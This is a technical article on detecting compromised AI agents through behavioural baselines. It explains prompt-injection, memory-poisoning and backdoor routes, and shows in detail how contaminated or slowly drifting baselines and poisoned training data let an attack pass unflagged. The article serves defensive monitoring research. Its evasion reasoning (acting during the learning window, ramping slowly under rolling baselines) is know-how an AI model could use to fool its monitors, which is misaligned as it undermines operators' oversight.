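# Limits of behavioural anomaly detection for compromised AI agents: contaminated baselines, false alarms and the place of kill switches

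## How a behavioural anomaly detector watches an agent

Behavioural anomaly detection records how a user, program or machine normally acts and raises an alert when later behaviour departs from that record. It began around 1980 as a way to find intruders on shared computers. Researchers and cloud providers now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail, databases, code execution or payment services. The aim is to detect a compromised agent, one that acts for someone other than its legitimate operator because an attacker has tampered with its instructions, memory, tools, credentials or model. An alert may lead to a closer look at the agent's work or the suspension of its credentials, depending on how much the operator trusts the alert. The most drastic response is a hard kill switch, a mechanism outside the agent that immediately ends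 its execution and access and prevents a restart.

### The agent and how attackers compromise it

Suppose an agent handles invoices for a company. It reads incoming mail, looks up the sender in a list of suppliers, queries a database for the matching order, writes an entry to the ledger and mails a reply. It sends about 40 messages a day with a standard deviation of 5, so on roughly two days in three it sends between 35 and 45. A session is the handling of one invoice from start to finish. Each step in a session is a tool call, with arguments (the supplier's name, the amount) and a result. The agent's trace is the recorded sequence of these calls, arguments and results. The company can collect it without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which presents one such detector, takes its traces from a gateway that logs whatever passes between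 the agent and its tools.

Attackers often compromise an agent through the text it reads. An email or web page can contain instructions that the language model may follow as though the operator had written them. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks. A user asks who else is invited to a networking event. The agent opens the calendar entry, reads an instruction in the description to email an attacker's address, and sends the email. For the invoice agent, an attached PDF could contain an instruction to use a new bank account.

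Poisoned memory works in a similar way but lasts longer. An agent that keeps notes between sessions will reuse a false note about a supplier's account every time that supplier writes. A malicious tool or software package can mislead the agent through its description or its results. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) describes a compromised server that swaps "true" for "false" in the answer to a safety check, after which the agent makes the wrong decision by itself. An attacker with stolen credentials can call the agent's tools directly under its name. Finally, someone may have tampered with the model's weights or training data so that it misbehaves on its own, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears. A tampered model can be in place from the agent's first day of use, whereas a planted instruction often affects only one session.

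### From traces to an alert

To build a detector, the operator first chooses a baseline window, the period whose traces will represent normal behaviour. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a page of guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends two to four weeks for each agent. The measurements it lists include how often the agent picks each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes and how often it passes a case to a human. For the invoice agent, four working weeks would contain about 800 messages.

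Software then turns the traces into features, which are numbers or symbols that a model can compare. A feature is of no use if it leaves out the part of a call that the attacker changes. For example, an invoice payment to a fraudster goes through the same tool as a legitimate one, at the same time of day and for a similar amount, and differs only in the account number. Zavrak argues that attacks on agents mostly change the content of tool calls and not their outward pattern. In his tests, a detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a coarse code for the arguments did much worse than one that also used the text of arguments and responses.

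From the features the software fits the baseline, the model of normal behaviour against which it compares everything that follows. Each new trace or action receives an anomaly score, a number for how far it departs from the baseline, and a score beyond a chosen threshold produces an alert. A very simple version needs only the daily message count. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultancy's study of audit logs for a customer with several large computers, reported any session in which a measurement lay more than 2.58 standard deviations from its mean. For the invoice agent that is 12.9 messages, so 53 or more in a day would raise an alert, and so would 27 or fewer. If the daily counts follow a normal distribution, about one healthy day in a hundred falls outside these limits. (The study put the share at five percent, which is too high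 for this cut-off.)

Four quantities describe how well a detector does. Suppose the invoice agent has completed 1,000 sessions and an attacker controlled 10 of them. Prevalence, the share of sessions that are compromised, is 1%. Suppose also that the detector flags 8 of those 10 sessions and 20 of the 990 healthy ones. Its recall, the share of compromised sessions it flags, is 80%, and its false-positive rate, the share of healthy sessions it flags, is about 2%. The operator has 28 alerts to read and 8 of them are real, so precision, the share of alerts that are real, is about 29%. Some of the other 20 will be hard negatives, healthy sessions that look compromised, for example because a supplier really has changed banks. An evaluator can measure recall and the false-positive rate on a test set, but precision also depends on the prevalence where the detector runs, which cannot be measured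 on a test set.

Detection delay is the number of actions, or the time, between the start of compromised behaviour and the alert. Zavrak's detector classifies a session only after its last call, which suits an audit but is too late to stop a payment. Shavit tested a detector that computes its features over the latest 20 calls. When it builds its baseline within the session it watches, it produces no score before the twentieth call. Runs in AgentDojo are three to five calls long, so Shavit had to join 20 to 30 tasks into one session to test the method. An invoice session of five calls would be over, and the money sent, before such a detector produced a score.

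### What counts as normal

The oldest kind of baseline consists of counts and rates. In Shavit's version, the features are the share of calls that go to each tool, the variety of each tool's arguments, the timing between calls, and a score for how well recent calls fit the user's request. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of features lies from its average, adjusting for how much each feature usually varies and which features rise and fall together. Ten extra messages therefore score as less anomalous on a day with ten extra ledger entries than on a day with no new entries. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of AI agents, recommends such a profile for each deployment, covering the mix of tools, their rates and arguments, and the cost of running them.

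Counts take little computation and are easy to explain to whoever reads the alert, but they depend on regular habits. James P. Anderson Co. compared five computer users' logons hour by hour on two days about three weeks apart and added up the squared differences. Three users scored 0, 8 and 11, and the other two scored 41 and 107, so a reviewer would look at those two first. The company also noted that if a user normally works at any hour of any day, use outside normal hours is impossible to detect. An agent that processes mail around the clock is such a user. Counts also don't record order, and one fraudulent message among 40 leaves the daily total unchanged.

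Recording sequences of calls preserves their order. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, defined a program's normal behaviour by short-range correlations in its system calls, meaning which requests to the operating system tend to occur close together. In their first experiments, this definition stayed stable while standard Unix programs ran normally, and it exposed several common intrusions through the mail program sendmail and the printing program lpr. For the invoice agent, a simple detector of this type would store every run of three consecutive calls from the baseline window. The list would include "read mail, look up supplier, query database" but might not include "read mail, query database, send mail", whose first appearance would then count as an anomaly. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System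 Calls*, collected normal sequences by tracing programs in live use and also produced them synthetically by exercising as many of a program's normal modes as possible.

The more recent *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) replaces the stored list with a neural network trained on 5,752 good agent trajectories. The network learns to match a task with the steps that belong to it and to reconstruct those steps in order, so a plan that suits another task, or one with a senseless step in the middle, should fit badly. Advani had first tried averaging the steps into a single set of numbers, but this hid one bad step among the good ones. Although the network trained only on good trajectories, Advani set its alert threshold on a validation set that also contained anomalies, which a language model had written by inserting wrong steps. The threshold therefore still depended on an assumption about what a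 bad trajectory looks like.

Graphs and templates describe which calls may lead to which others. Zavrak draws each session as a graph in which every call is a node. He links two calls if one directly follows the other, or if part of the earlier call's result appears in the later call's arguments, as when the agent reads a file and then emails it. His detector learns from labelled attacks as well as healthy sessions, so it is not strictly an anomaly detector, but an anomaly detector can use the same graphs.

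Liu and colleagues build TraceAegis from past normal traces alone. Their example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent first calls two tools that extract symptom keywords and analyse the patient's description, and then calls the tools of one or more departments. The software assigns each tool to a level based on the order of calls across many traces. Tools on one level are followed by tools on the level directly below. Tools on the same level can be called in any order, because a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort may go to orthopaedics or to psychiatry first. The software then cuts each trace into small units that respect the levels. A trace that includes both departments becomes two units, each with the same opening steps and one department at the end.

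TraceAegis next attaches conditions to the units. Knee pain might have led to an orthopaedic referral in one past trace, and arm pain in another. A language model merges such cases into a general rule that either symptom can justify the referral. A new trace goes through two checks. The structural check looks for units that never occurred in past traces, such as a department call that precedes the symptom analysis. If the trace passes, the semantic check tests whether the conditions hold. Foot pain followed by a referral to the ear, nose and throat department follows a familiar order but fails the semantic check.

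Liu and colleagues also describe an attack on an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities, carried out in a security exercise inside a technology company. The attackers hid their payload in a configuration file in a public repository. After reading the file, the agent wrote its report before running the verification step that should have come first. A script that opened an outside connection had also replaced a web address that normally pointed to legitimate code. TraceAegis caught the changes in order and content, although the attack contained no openly malicious text.

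### Anomaly detection and fixed rules

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces intrusion detection to a 1980 study by James P. Anderson Co. Among other threats, the study considered the masquerader, who uses someone else's identifier and password and so appears to the computer as the legitimate user. Because the masquerader's activity is added to the real user's, it should show in the audit records as use at odd times, unusually frequent use, unusually large volumes of data, or unfamiliar patterns of access to programs and data. An attacker who has stolen an agent's credentials is in the same position today. Later work, including Dorothy Denning's in 1987, expanded on these ideas and led to two strategies. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. Policy detection, as Axelsson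 calls it, involves deciding in advance which behaviour is undesirable.

A fixed rule is a condition written in advance that needs no learned baseline. The invoice agent might have a spending cap, a list of forbidden destinations and a ban on changing a supplier's bank details without human approval. Such rules work from the start, and the agent's past behaviour cannot loosen them. But somebody has to think of each rule, and Liu and colleagues object that comprehensive rules take a lot of manual work and still leave gaps.

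A system can narrow the gap without learning from past behaviour. In Shavit's proposed system, a language model turns each request into a plan of permitted tools and argument values before the agent reads any outside content, and ordinary code checks every call against the plan. For the networking event, the plan contained only calendar and contact lookups, so the check blocked the outgoing mail. The check also blocks legitimate steps that the plan omits.

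Anomaly detection is attractive because it can catch an attack nobody has described yet. The operator does not have to foresee the hidden line in the PDF or the poisoned note, as long as the resulting behaviour differs enough from the baseline. That condition is hard to meet. According to the 1980 study, no satisfactory statistical method can detect small misuses of authorised access, and a user who can suppress the audit records is even harder to find, which is a good reason to log an agent's calls outside the agent. In addition to statistical checks, the study's prototype compared each session with absolute limits, and it applied only those limits to users without a history.

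The other condition is that the baseline window contains no compromised behaviour. Zavrak explicitly assumes access to a collection of benign sessions for training. Shavit fits one of his baselines to each user's earlier benign sessions, and TraceAegis starts from historical traces that Liu and colleagues take to be normal. This assumption is safe in a benchmark because the researchers produced the sessions and know which ones contain an attack. A company that switches on a detector for an agent already at work has a few weeks of traces and usually no such labels. If some of those traces are contaminated, meaning that they already contain compromised behaviour, the detector learns that behaviour as normal.

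## Why a compromise that predates the baseline looks normal

An anomaly detector compares an agent with its own past, so it can only detect changes. If an attacker controlled the agent before the baseline window opened and continues the same way afterwards, there is no change to detect. The detector can work as designed and still give the agent an anomaly score near zero.

### Two explanations for the same traces

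Suppose the invoice agent has sent a copy of every paid invoice to an outside mail address since the first day of the baseline window. The address could belong to the company's accountants, who asked for the copies, or to an attacker who changed the agent's instructions the week before the window began. The traces are identical in either case, including the arguments of each call.

A detector is a rule that takes traces from the baseline window and from later, and returns either an alert or no alert. If a healthy agent and a compromised agent produce each possible trace with the same probability in both periods, any such rule raises alerts equally often for both, so its recall equals its false-positive rate. An operator who tunes the rule to flag 1% of healthy sessions will catch 1% of compromised ones, and could do as well by flagging 1% of sessions at random.

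Neither more data nor a stronger model helps to distinguish the two explanations. A year of traces gives a better estimate of q than a month does, but both explanations predict the same q. An operator who thought beforehand that the agent had a 1% chance of being compromised should still think 1% after reading every trace. Changing that probability requires information from outside the window, such as a phone call to the accountants, a register of approved addresses, or older traces from before the attacker arrived.

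Real attackers are often less tidy than this. A compromised invoice agent might export the whole supplier database every night, and anyone who read the traces would find that odd because they already know what invoice work involves, not because of anything in the baseline window. A language model that judges traces has some of the same knowledge, though it is uncertain how much this helps. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service agents that leave a task unfinished without raising an error. They asked a language model whether each run had failed, and it answered yes for 99% of them. Ranking the runs by the probability the model gave to that answer identified failures no better than chance. The test covered quiet failures rather than attacks and used one model with one prompt, so it is only a warning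 against relying on such a judge.

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a clean baseline, as do the designers of the detectors described earlier. Its detector turns the work of several cooperating agents into a graph, measures how far it lies from graphs of benign work, and is trained only on benign workflows. The paper argues that the detector therefore extends to unseen attacks, since anything that breaks the regularities of benign work should score highly. That is reasonable for an attack that starts after training, but an attack already present in the training workflows is one of those regularities. *ProvAgent* (2026), which describes a detector for intrusions into computer systems, makes the same assumption and concedes that it can be hard to meet when the operator already suspects a compromise, which is also when an operator most wants a detector.

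### How few bad days it takes

Suppose a compromise adds 20 messages a day to the invoice agent's usual 40 (standard deviation 5), and the operator sets the alert at three standard deviations from the mean in either direction. With a clean baseline, a day with 60 messages is 4.0 standard deviations above the mean and raises an alert. If the attacker was active on every day of the baseline window, the mean is 60 and the same day raises no alert. Once somebody repairs the agent and it goes back to 40 messages a day, that count is 4.0 standard deviations below the mean and raises an alert.

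Most contaminated windows will contain both healthy and compromised days. If a share ε of the days is compromised, the baseline mean is 40 + 20ε and the variance is 25 + 400ε(1 − ε). The 25 is the ordinary daily variance, 5 squared, and the other term comes from mixing two kinds of day whose averages lie 20 messages apart. Contamination therefore moves the mean towards the attack and widens the range that counts as normal. At low contamination, the widening accounts for most of the loss in detection, as the figures for a 30-day window show. The last column assumes that counts on attack days are normally distributed around 60, again with a standard deviation of 5.

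| Contaminated days out of 30 | Baseline mean | Baseline standard deviation | Score of a 60-message day | Score of a 40-message day | Attack days that raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 84% |
| 1 | 40.7 | 6.2 | 3.1 | −0.1 | 57% |
| 2 | 41.3 | 7.1 | 2.6 | −0.2 | 31% |
| 3 | 42.0 | 7.8 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 14% |
| 15 | 50.0 | 11.2 | 0.9 | −0.9 | under 0.1% |
| 30 | 60.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.3% |

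With one contaminated day in the baseline window, the average attack day still just exceeds the alert threshold. With two it falls below the threshold, and with three it falls well below. Busier attack days can still trigger an alert. With two contaminated days, the chance of an alert is 31% per day, or about 92% over a week if the days are independent, so the contamination mostly delays detection. Fifteen or more contaminated days hide the attack permanently.

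Even a very large attack can go undetected if the baseline window contains attack days of the same size. If the attack adds D messages a day, both in the window and later, the average attack day scores D(1 − ε)/√(25 + D²ε(1 − ε)). However large D becomes, this score stays below √((1 − ε)/ε). The limit is 3.0 with three contaminated days in 30 and about 2.5 with four. An attacker who sent a million extra messages on each of four days in the window could send a million extra a day afterwards without an alert, although a cap on outgoing mail would stop this on the first day. An attack that grows after the window closes is easier to catch, because the baseline contains only the smaller version.

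These figures apply to a baseline made of a mean and a standard deviation. A baseline made of a list can be more fragile. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection*, a documentation page for a system that runs AI agents, describes a profile that stores every network domain, file path and tool an agent has used. The first contact with an unknown domain raises a medium-severity alert. But if the agent contacted the attacker's domain even once while the software was building the profile, the domain is already on the list and later contacts raise no such alert. The list of three-call sequences described earlier has the same weakness, because a sequence needs to occur only once to count as normal.

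NabaOS also compares an agent's tool calls in the current hour with its hourly average, and alerts when the ratio exceeds three. If the invoice agent's calls rose in proportion to its messages, the ratio would be 1.5, so this rule would miss the attack even with a clean baseline.

The way operators set the threshold also limits how many compromised traces can be flagged. Zhang and colleagues choose what share of benign workflows they are willing to flag, then set the threshold so that only that share of the training workflows scores above it. Naagarajan and Streif do the same with successful runs. If the chosen share is 1%, at most 1% of the traces in the window can score above the threshold. If 3% of the traces are compromised, only a third of the compromised ones can be above it, even if they all score higher than every healthy trace. At 10% contamination, only a tenth can. A better scoring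 model can't raise this limit, and later attack sessions of the same kind will evade detection at about the same rate as those in the window.

### A ceiling on the evidence from one action

A more general limit applies to any detector that works by asking how likely an action is under the baseline. Let p₀ be the probabilities of a healthy agent's actions and p₁ the probabilities of the attacker's. If the attacker produced a share ε of the actions in the window, the baseline is the mixture

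q = (1 − ε)p₀ + εp₁.

When the agent takes an action x, the usual measure of how strongly x points to the attacker is the log-likelihood ratio, ln(p₁(x)/q(x)), which compares the probability of x under the attacker with its probability under the baseline. The baseline mixture q(x) includes the term εp₁(x), so q(x) is at least εp₁(x). The ratio is therefore at most 1/ε, and its logarithm is at most ln(1/ε).

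With a clean baseline there is no ceiling. An action that a healthy agent never takes has a probability of zero under q, so a single occurrence is conclusive. The ceiling is 4.6 at 1% contamination, 2.3 at 10%, 0.7 at 50% and 0 at 100%. A value of 2.3 means that the attacker is ten times as likely as the baseline to produce the action. If the operator believed beforehand that one action in a thousand was the attacker's, evidence of this strength raises the probability that this action was the attacker's to about 1%, and few people would shut down an agent over that. The calculation also overstates what a detector can do, because it assumes exact probabilities for the attacker's actions, which nobody has in practice.

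If actions are independent, the evidence from 20 attack actions in a row can add up to 20 × 2.3 = 46, which is overwhelming. A detector that adds up scores can therefore still easily catch an attacker who produced 10% of the actions in the window and later takes over the agent completely.

The calculation changes if the attacker controlled whole sessions. If 10% of the sessions in the window followed the attacker's script from start to finish, the ceiling of 2.3 applies to the whole session, however many calls it contains, because the window contains complete copies of the attack. If the attacker controlled every session, the ceiling is 0, and adding more sessions doesn't raise it.

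### Active, intermittent and dormant compromises

The amount of contamination depends on when the attacker acts. If the attacker is active throughout the baseline window, the detector has no healthy behaviour to compare with and cannot flag the malicious behaviour for as long as it continues unchanged. This probably suits an attacker who wants a steady supply of something, such as copies of invoices.

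An attacker may also act only occasionally, for example by diverting one invoice in ten. The baseline then contains both healthy and compromised sessions. A single diverted invoice can still stand out a little, up to the ceiling of 2.3. But if the attacker continues at the same rate after the baseline window closes, the mixture stays the same, so the agent's averages match the baseline and its weekly totals don't reveal the diversion.

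Intermittent attacks do leave a clue inside the window. With three contaminated days in 30, the message counts fall into two groups, 27 days near 40 and three days near 60. A reviewer who plotted the counts would see the groups immediately, but couldn't tell from them which group was the attack, or whether there was one, because a healthy agent that works through a backlog at the end of each month would produce the same pattern. To find out, the reviewer would have to look up what happened on those three days. Methods for cleaning a baseline often use such groups and assume that the smaller one is suspicious.

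A dormant compromise does nothing during the baseline window, so the baseline stays clean. The attacker may have planted a backdoor in the model's weights that activates on a certain phrase, or a false note in the agent's memory about a supplier who has not written yet. If the backdoor starts sending 20 extra messages a day in the third month, the first of those days scores the full 4.0.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) is more pessimistic. It classes dormant backdoors in model weights as undetectable by behavioural monitoring. It argues that there is no anomaly before the trigger, and that afterwards monitoring cannot tell the triggered response from intended behaviour unless the defender knows the trigger. The first claim is correct, but the second goes too far. A detector whose features include account numbers can flag the first payment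 to an unknown account without any knowledge of the trigger.

The survey's view does hold for a backdoor that imitates ordinary work. Suppose the trigger makes the agent approve an inflated invoice from a supplier it has paid many times. The trace looks like any other approval, and an uncompromised agent could have produced it by mistake. A backdoor may also need only one session, and a detector that scores completed sessions can't raise an alert until that session is over.

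An attacker who knows how long the learning period lasts can act during it or wait until it ends. Acting during it gets the behaviour into the baseline, but also exposes the attack to all the company's other controls. Waiting avoids early attention, but the attack is then compared with a clean baseline. For one large theft, waiting is probably better, because the attacker does not care about an alert an hour later.

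### How an agent comes to be compromised before the window closes

Companies build agents from parts made by other people, which may include a model fine-tuned by a contractor, servers that provide tools, software packages, and skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. An attacker who has altered any of these parts has compromised the agent before it starts work. Zhang and colleagues list tampered tool descriptions as one way to attack an agent. These descriptions tell the model what each tool does, and the model normally receives a tool's description every time it works with that tool, so an altered description can affect every session from the first day.

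A new agent can also inherit a compromise from an older system. If the company copies an earlier agent's memory into the new one, any false notes are copied too. If the new agent takes over a mail account whose password an attacker already has, the attacker's messages appear in the agent's logs from the start.

In the security exercise described earlier, TraceAegis detected that a code-scanning agent had written its report before the verification step. If the agent had already been scanning the attackers' planted file during the baseline window, the baseline traces would have included the wrong order too, and the call-order check would not have flagged it.

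A longer learning period gives attackers more time to get their activity into the baseline. AWS recommends two to four weeks, while NabaOS defaults to 24 hours, during which it records everything and raises no alerts. According to the NabaOS documentation, one full day is enough to see the pattern because most agents follow a daily routine, such as checking mail at 7 a.m. and sending a digest at 6 p.m. The documentation also lists attacks during the learning period among the things the detector misses. A single day cannot cover weekends or the end of the month, and the documentation warns of false alarms in the first few days after learning ends.

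Suppose attackers compromise one agent per 1,000 agent-days, a rate assumed only for illustration. The chance that they compromise a given agent during a 30-day baseline window is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. In a fleet of 500 agents, that makes about 15 contaminated baselines. With a 24-hour window, the chance is 0.1%, or on average one contaminated baseline for every two fleets of that size.

If a compromise begins on a random day of the 30-day window and continues until the end, it contaminates about half of the window on average. Two contaminated days were enough to bring the invoice attacker's average attack day below the threshold. Of the 15 compromised agents, perhaps one at most would have a baseline clean enough for its average attack day to exceed the threshold.

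This comparison counts only compromises that begin inside the window, which makes the 24-hour window look much safer. For an agent already at work, the attacker's dwell time (the time between the compromise and its discovery) also matters. If the dwell time is 30 days, the same rate of attack leaves about 15 of the 500 agents compromised without anyone knowing at any given moment. If the operator finishes building baselines at such a moment, and the attackers have been active all along, the baselines of all 15 agents contain compromised behaviour, whichever window the operator chose.

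The length of the window affects only how much of the baseline is contaminated. With a 24-hour window, nearly all of the 15 baselines consist entirely of compromised behaviour, because the attackers arrived before the recording began. With a 30-day window, the contamination ranges from one day to all 30. A short learning period therefore suits a new agent that the operator has reason to trust, but not one that has been running for months. Any later update to the baseline could also introduce contamination.

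### Experiments with contaminated baselines

Several research groups have added anomalies to detectors' training data and measured how much detection performance fell. The results vary widely, even at the same level of contamination.

Contaminating just 1% of the baseline can severely weaken detection if the attack is faint. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector meant to catch customers who copy a hosted language model by sending it large numbers of queries. The detector compares batches of 1,500 incoming queries with a pool of past benign queries. When 5% of the queries in a batch came from an attacker, it flagged 59.7% of such batches. After 1% of the pool was contaminated with attack queries, it flagged only 31.0%. Contamination of 5% and 10% lowered the detection rate further.

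The attack queries make the pool more similar to the attack, much as happened with the invoice agent's baseline. They could also raise the detection threshold. Liu, Guo and Dong set it by comparing random batches from the pool with each other, and batches from a contaminated pool probably differ more.

The same 1% did far less harm in a radar study. In *Near Out-of-Distribution Detection for Low-Resolution Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2022) simulated the echoes of helicopter-like targets with one, two, four or six rotor blades. They trained detectors on one type of target and tested whether the other types scored as anomalies. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, which is 50% for guessing. One detector, Deep SVDD, is a neural network that gathers normal cases around a central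 point. Adding 1% of another type to its training data lowered its AUC from 83.0% to 80.8%, and from 78.3% to 76.0% when two types of target counted as normal.

Bauw and colleagues tested four neural detectors in both set-ups, and all eight averages fell, by between 2 and 4 points. Results varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a fall of 2 points means little by itself, but a small real loss is likely because all eight averages fell.

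Detection worsens further at higher levels of contamination. *ContraLog* (2026) presents a detector for computer logs and tests it on logs from HDFS, a file system for large groups of computers. The researchers contaminated the training data by relabelling some abnormal sequences as normal. Performance fell moderately with up to 2% contamination and more steeply from 3%. At 5%, the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, had fallen to 62%.

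*An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares contamination of 0.1% with 31.6%, the natural share of anomalies in the Satellite dataset. At the higher level, the AUC of Deep SVDD fell from 85.9% to 68.2%. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, fell from 82.1% to 62.0%. MAF, which estimates how probable each input is, fell from 95.3% to 72.3%. The results at 0.1% varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points for the autoencoder, but a loss of around 20 points in three quite different detectors is hard to attribute to chance.

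Contamination barely affects some detectors. In another test by Kim and colleagues, on images of handwritten digits, the AUC of MAF was 89.4% with 5% contamination and 90.1% with 20%, while that of Deep SVDD fell from 85.8% to 77.0%. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) also found large differences between detectors at contamination levels of up to 10%. The performance of principal component analysis, isolation forests and two other methods that summarise the data more coarsely changed much less than that of others. The detectors' ranking on clean data was a poor guide to their ranking on contaminated data, so an operator who picks the best detector on a clean benchmark may pick one that performs poorly when the data is contaminated.

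The kind of anomaly matters as well. In *RoSAS*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied contamination from 0% to 8% on eleven datasets from fields including network security, medicine and finance. They gave each detector 30 labelled anomalies to learn from, more than most operators of agents would have. Performance generally fell as contamination rose. Most detectors stayed stable on three datasets, two of network intrusions and one of handwritten digits. On four others, including two of network intrusions and one of credit card fraud, the hidden anomalies made normal and abnormal data harder to tell apart.

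Xu and colleagues suggest that the anomalies added to the stable datasets were isolated cases, which a model can easily disregard. If they are right, this is a problem for monitoring agents, because a compromised agent that follows the same malicious instruction every day produces a tight cluster of similar traces, and a model that fits its training data closely will treat that cluster as a normal pattern.

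Naagarajan and Streif ran such a test on a language-model agent that handled airline and retail requests from simulated customers. They built the baseline from 21 successful runs, then added one to nine failed runs (4.5% to 30% of the enlarged baseline) and measured how well the detector distinguished the remaining failures from successes. They repeated the test 50 times at each level with different failed runs.

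One version of the detector used the conversation text, and its AUC dropped steadily from 85.7% to 75.3%. The other used the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes just before each action. Its AUC was 84.2% with a clean baseline and 84.9% at 30% contamination, so contamination had practically no effect on it.

The researchers attribute the difference to what each version averages. The text version represents a whole run as a single point, so each failed run adds its distinctive final message, in which the agent gives up, to the baseline. The internal version averages over individual steps. The agent works normally until it stops, so most steps in a failed run are ordinary and the run barely moves the average.

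This result is encouraging for operators who can read a model's activations, though a company that rents a model through an online service usually cannot. The result may not carry over to attacks. An agent that diverts one payment at the end of an ordinary session would resemble the failed runs in the experiment, which had many normal steps and a single bad one. But if an attacker has rewritten an agent's instructions, the agent may behave differently at every step, and the internal average would then shift too.

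## How updating the baseline can absorb an attack

An operator cannot keep one baseline forever, because healthy agents change too. The vendor releases a new version of the language model, someone rewrites the prompt, or the company adds a tool or takes on new suppliers. Such legitimate change is usually called drift, and it can ruin a detector. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes an industrial test plant that researchers recorded at two different times. A detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data until the researchers retrained it.

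But new data also contains whatever an attacker has done in the meantime, so a baseline that started clean can become contaminated.

### Frozen, rolling and reviewed baselines

A frozen baseline never changes after the first window. A rolling baseline always covers the most recent period, such as the last 30 days. A reviewed baseline stays frozen until a person reviews recent traces and approves a new baseline.

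Suppose an attacker compromises the invoice agent just after a clean 30-day window. The number of malicious messages grows steadily from zero to 20 a day over 100 days. The table shows the anomaly score of an average day under each rule. The alert threshold is still three standard deviations. In the last column, a reviewer who hasn't noticed the attack approves the previous 30 days as the new baseline at the end of day 60.

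| Day | Malicious messages | Frozen | Rolling, 30 days | Reviewed, attack missed on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 75 | 15 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 20 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The frozen baseline has probably produced an alert by about day 37, when the attack adds only seven messages a day, because ordinary variation can push the total over the threshold on a busy day. The rolling baseline rises with the attack. It produces an alert about one day in 185, compared with one in 370 for a healthy agent, and nobody would notice the difference. The reviewed baseline works like the frozen one until day 60. By then the reviewer has probably seen a few alerts and could have stopped the attack by checking who received the extra messages. If the reviewer approves the new baseline instead, the attacker gets more time.

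If there is no attacker and the company's business grows at the same pace instead, every number in the table stays the same. By day 100, the frozen baseline produces false alarms on most days, while the rolling baseline correctly produces almost none. Changing the length of the rolling window doesn't help, because a shorter window adapts faster to both the attack and the business growth.

A rolling baseline is better at catching sudden attacks. If the 20 extra messages all start on one day, that day scores 4.0, and the chance of at least one alert in the first few days is about 96%. But each attack day then enters the window, and after 30 days the window contains only attack days. If nobody acts on the early alerts, few more will follow.

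Designers of intrusion-detection systems have long known about this problem. The research institute SRI built an early system, NIDES, that updated its profile of each user daily and gradually discounted older data. SRI's slides on the system list "slowly moving to a new norm" among the ways to defeat it. The suggested remedies include comparing a user with a group, setting fixed prohibitions and testing for trends. By day 100, the invoice agent's average over the last 30 days is 17 messages above that of the original window, a difference of about 13 standard errors. A trend test would easily detect this increase, but it would detect an increase caused by growing business just as easily.

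In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found the same dilemma in a simulation with five language-model agents. The agents answered 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time, and kept up to date by asking each other. A monitor summarised all their answers as one number per step. With a frozen baseline, this number repeatedly fell outside the limits even though no agent was compromised. A rolling baseline of 200 steps avoided most of these false alarms.

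The researchers then made one agent give a meaningless reply to a growing share of questions, up to 75%. When the share reached its maximum within 10 steps, the monitor raised several alerts in a row. When the rise took 800 steps, the number mostly stayed within the limits. The slow attack also did more lasting harm, since the healthy agents' accuracy sank gradually and settled at a lower level than after the fast attack.

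Helm and colleagues also prove that a rolling baseline can detect a lasting shift only until its window fills with data from after the shift. Alerts then become as frequent as they were before the shift. Adding up small deviations over time doesn't help if they are measured from a rolling baseline. The proof assumes that healthy measurements are independent and follow a stable distribution, which the researchers concede is not true even of their own simulation. The simulation still shows a similar effect, though only for simple agents that answer questions from a database.

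### Poisoned network traffic

An attacker can also deliberately change the baseline to prepare for a later attack, which is known as poisoning. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured how much an attacker could gain this way. They used traffic data recorded every five minutes on 54 links of Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. Four such patterns described normal traffic, and the detector raised an alert when too much of the traffic at some moment did not fit them.

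The attacker in this study controls one site and plans to flood a target with traffic. In the week before the flood, while the detector collects its training data, the attacker adds fluctuating junk traffic along the same route. PCA bases its normal pattern on large variations in the data, so the pattern comes to include these fluctuations, and the later flood fits it better. Contaminated days widened the invoice agent's normal range in much the same way.

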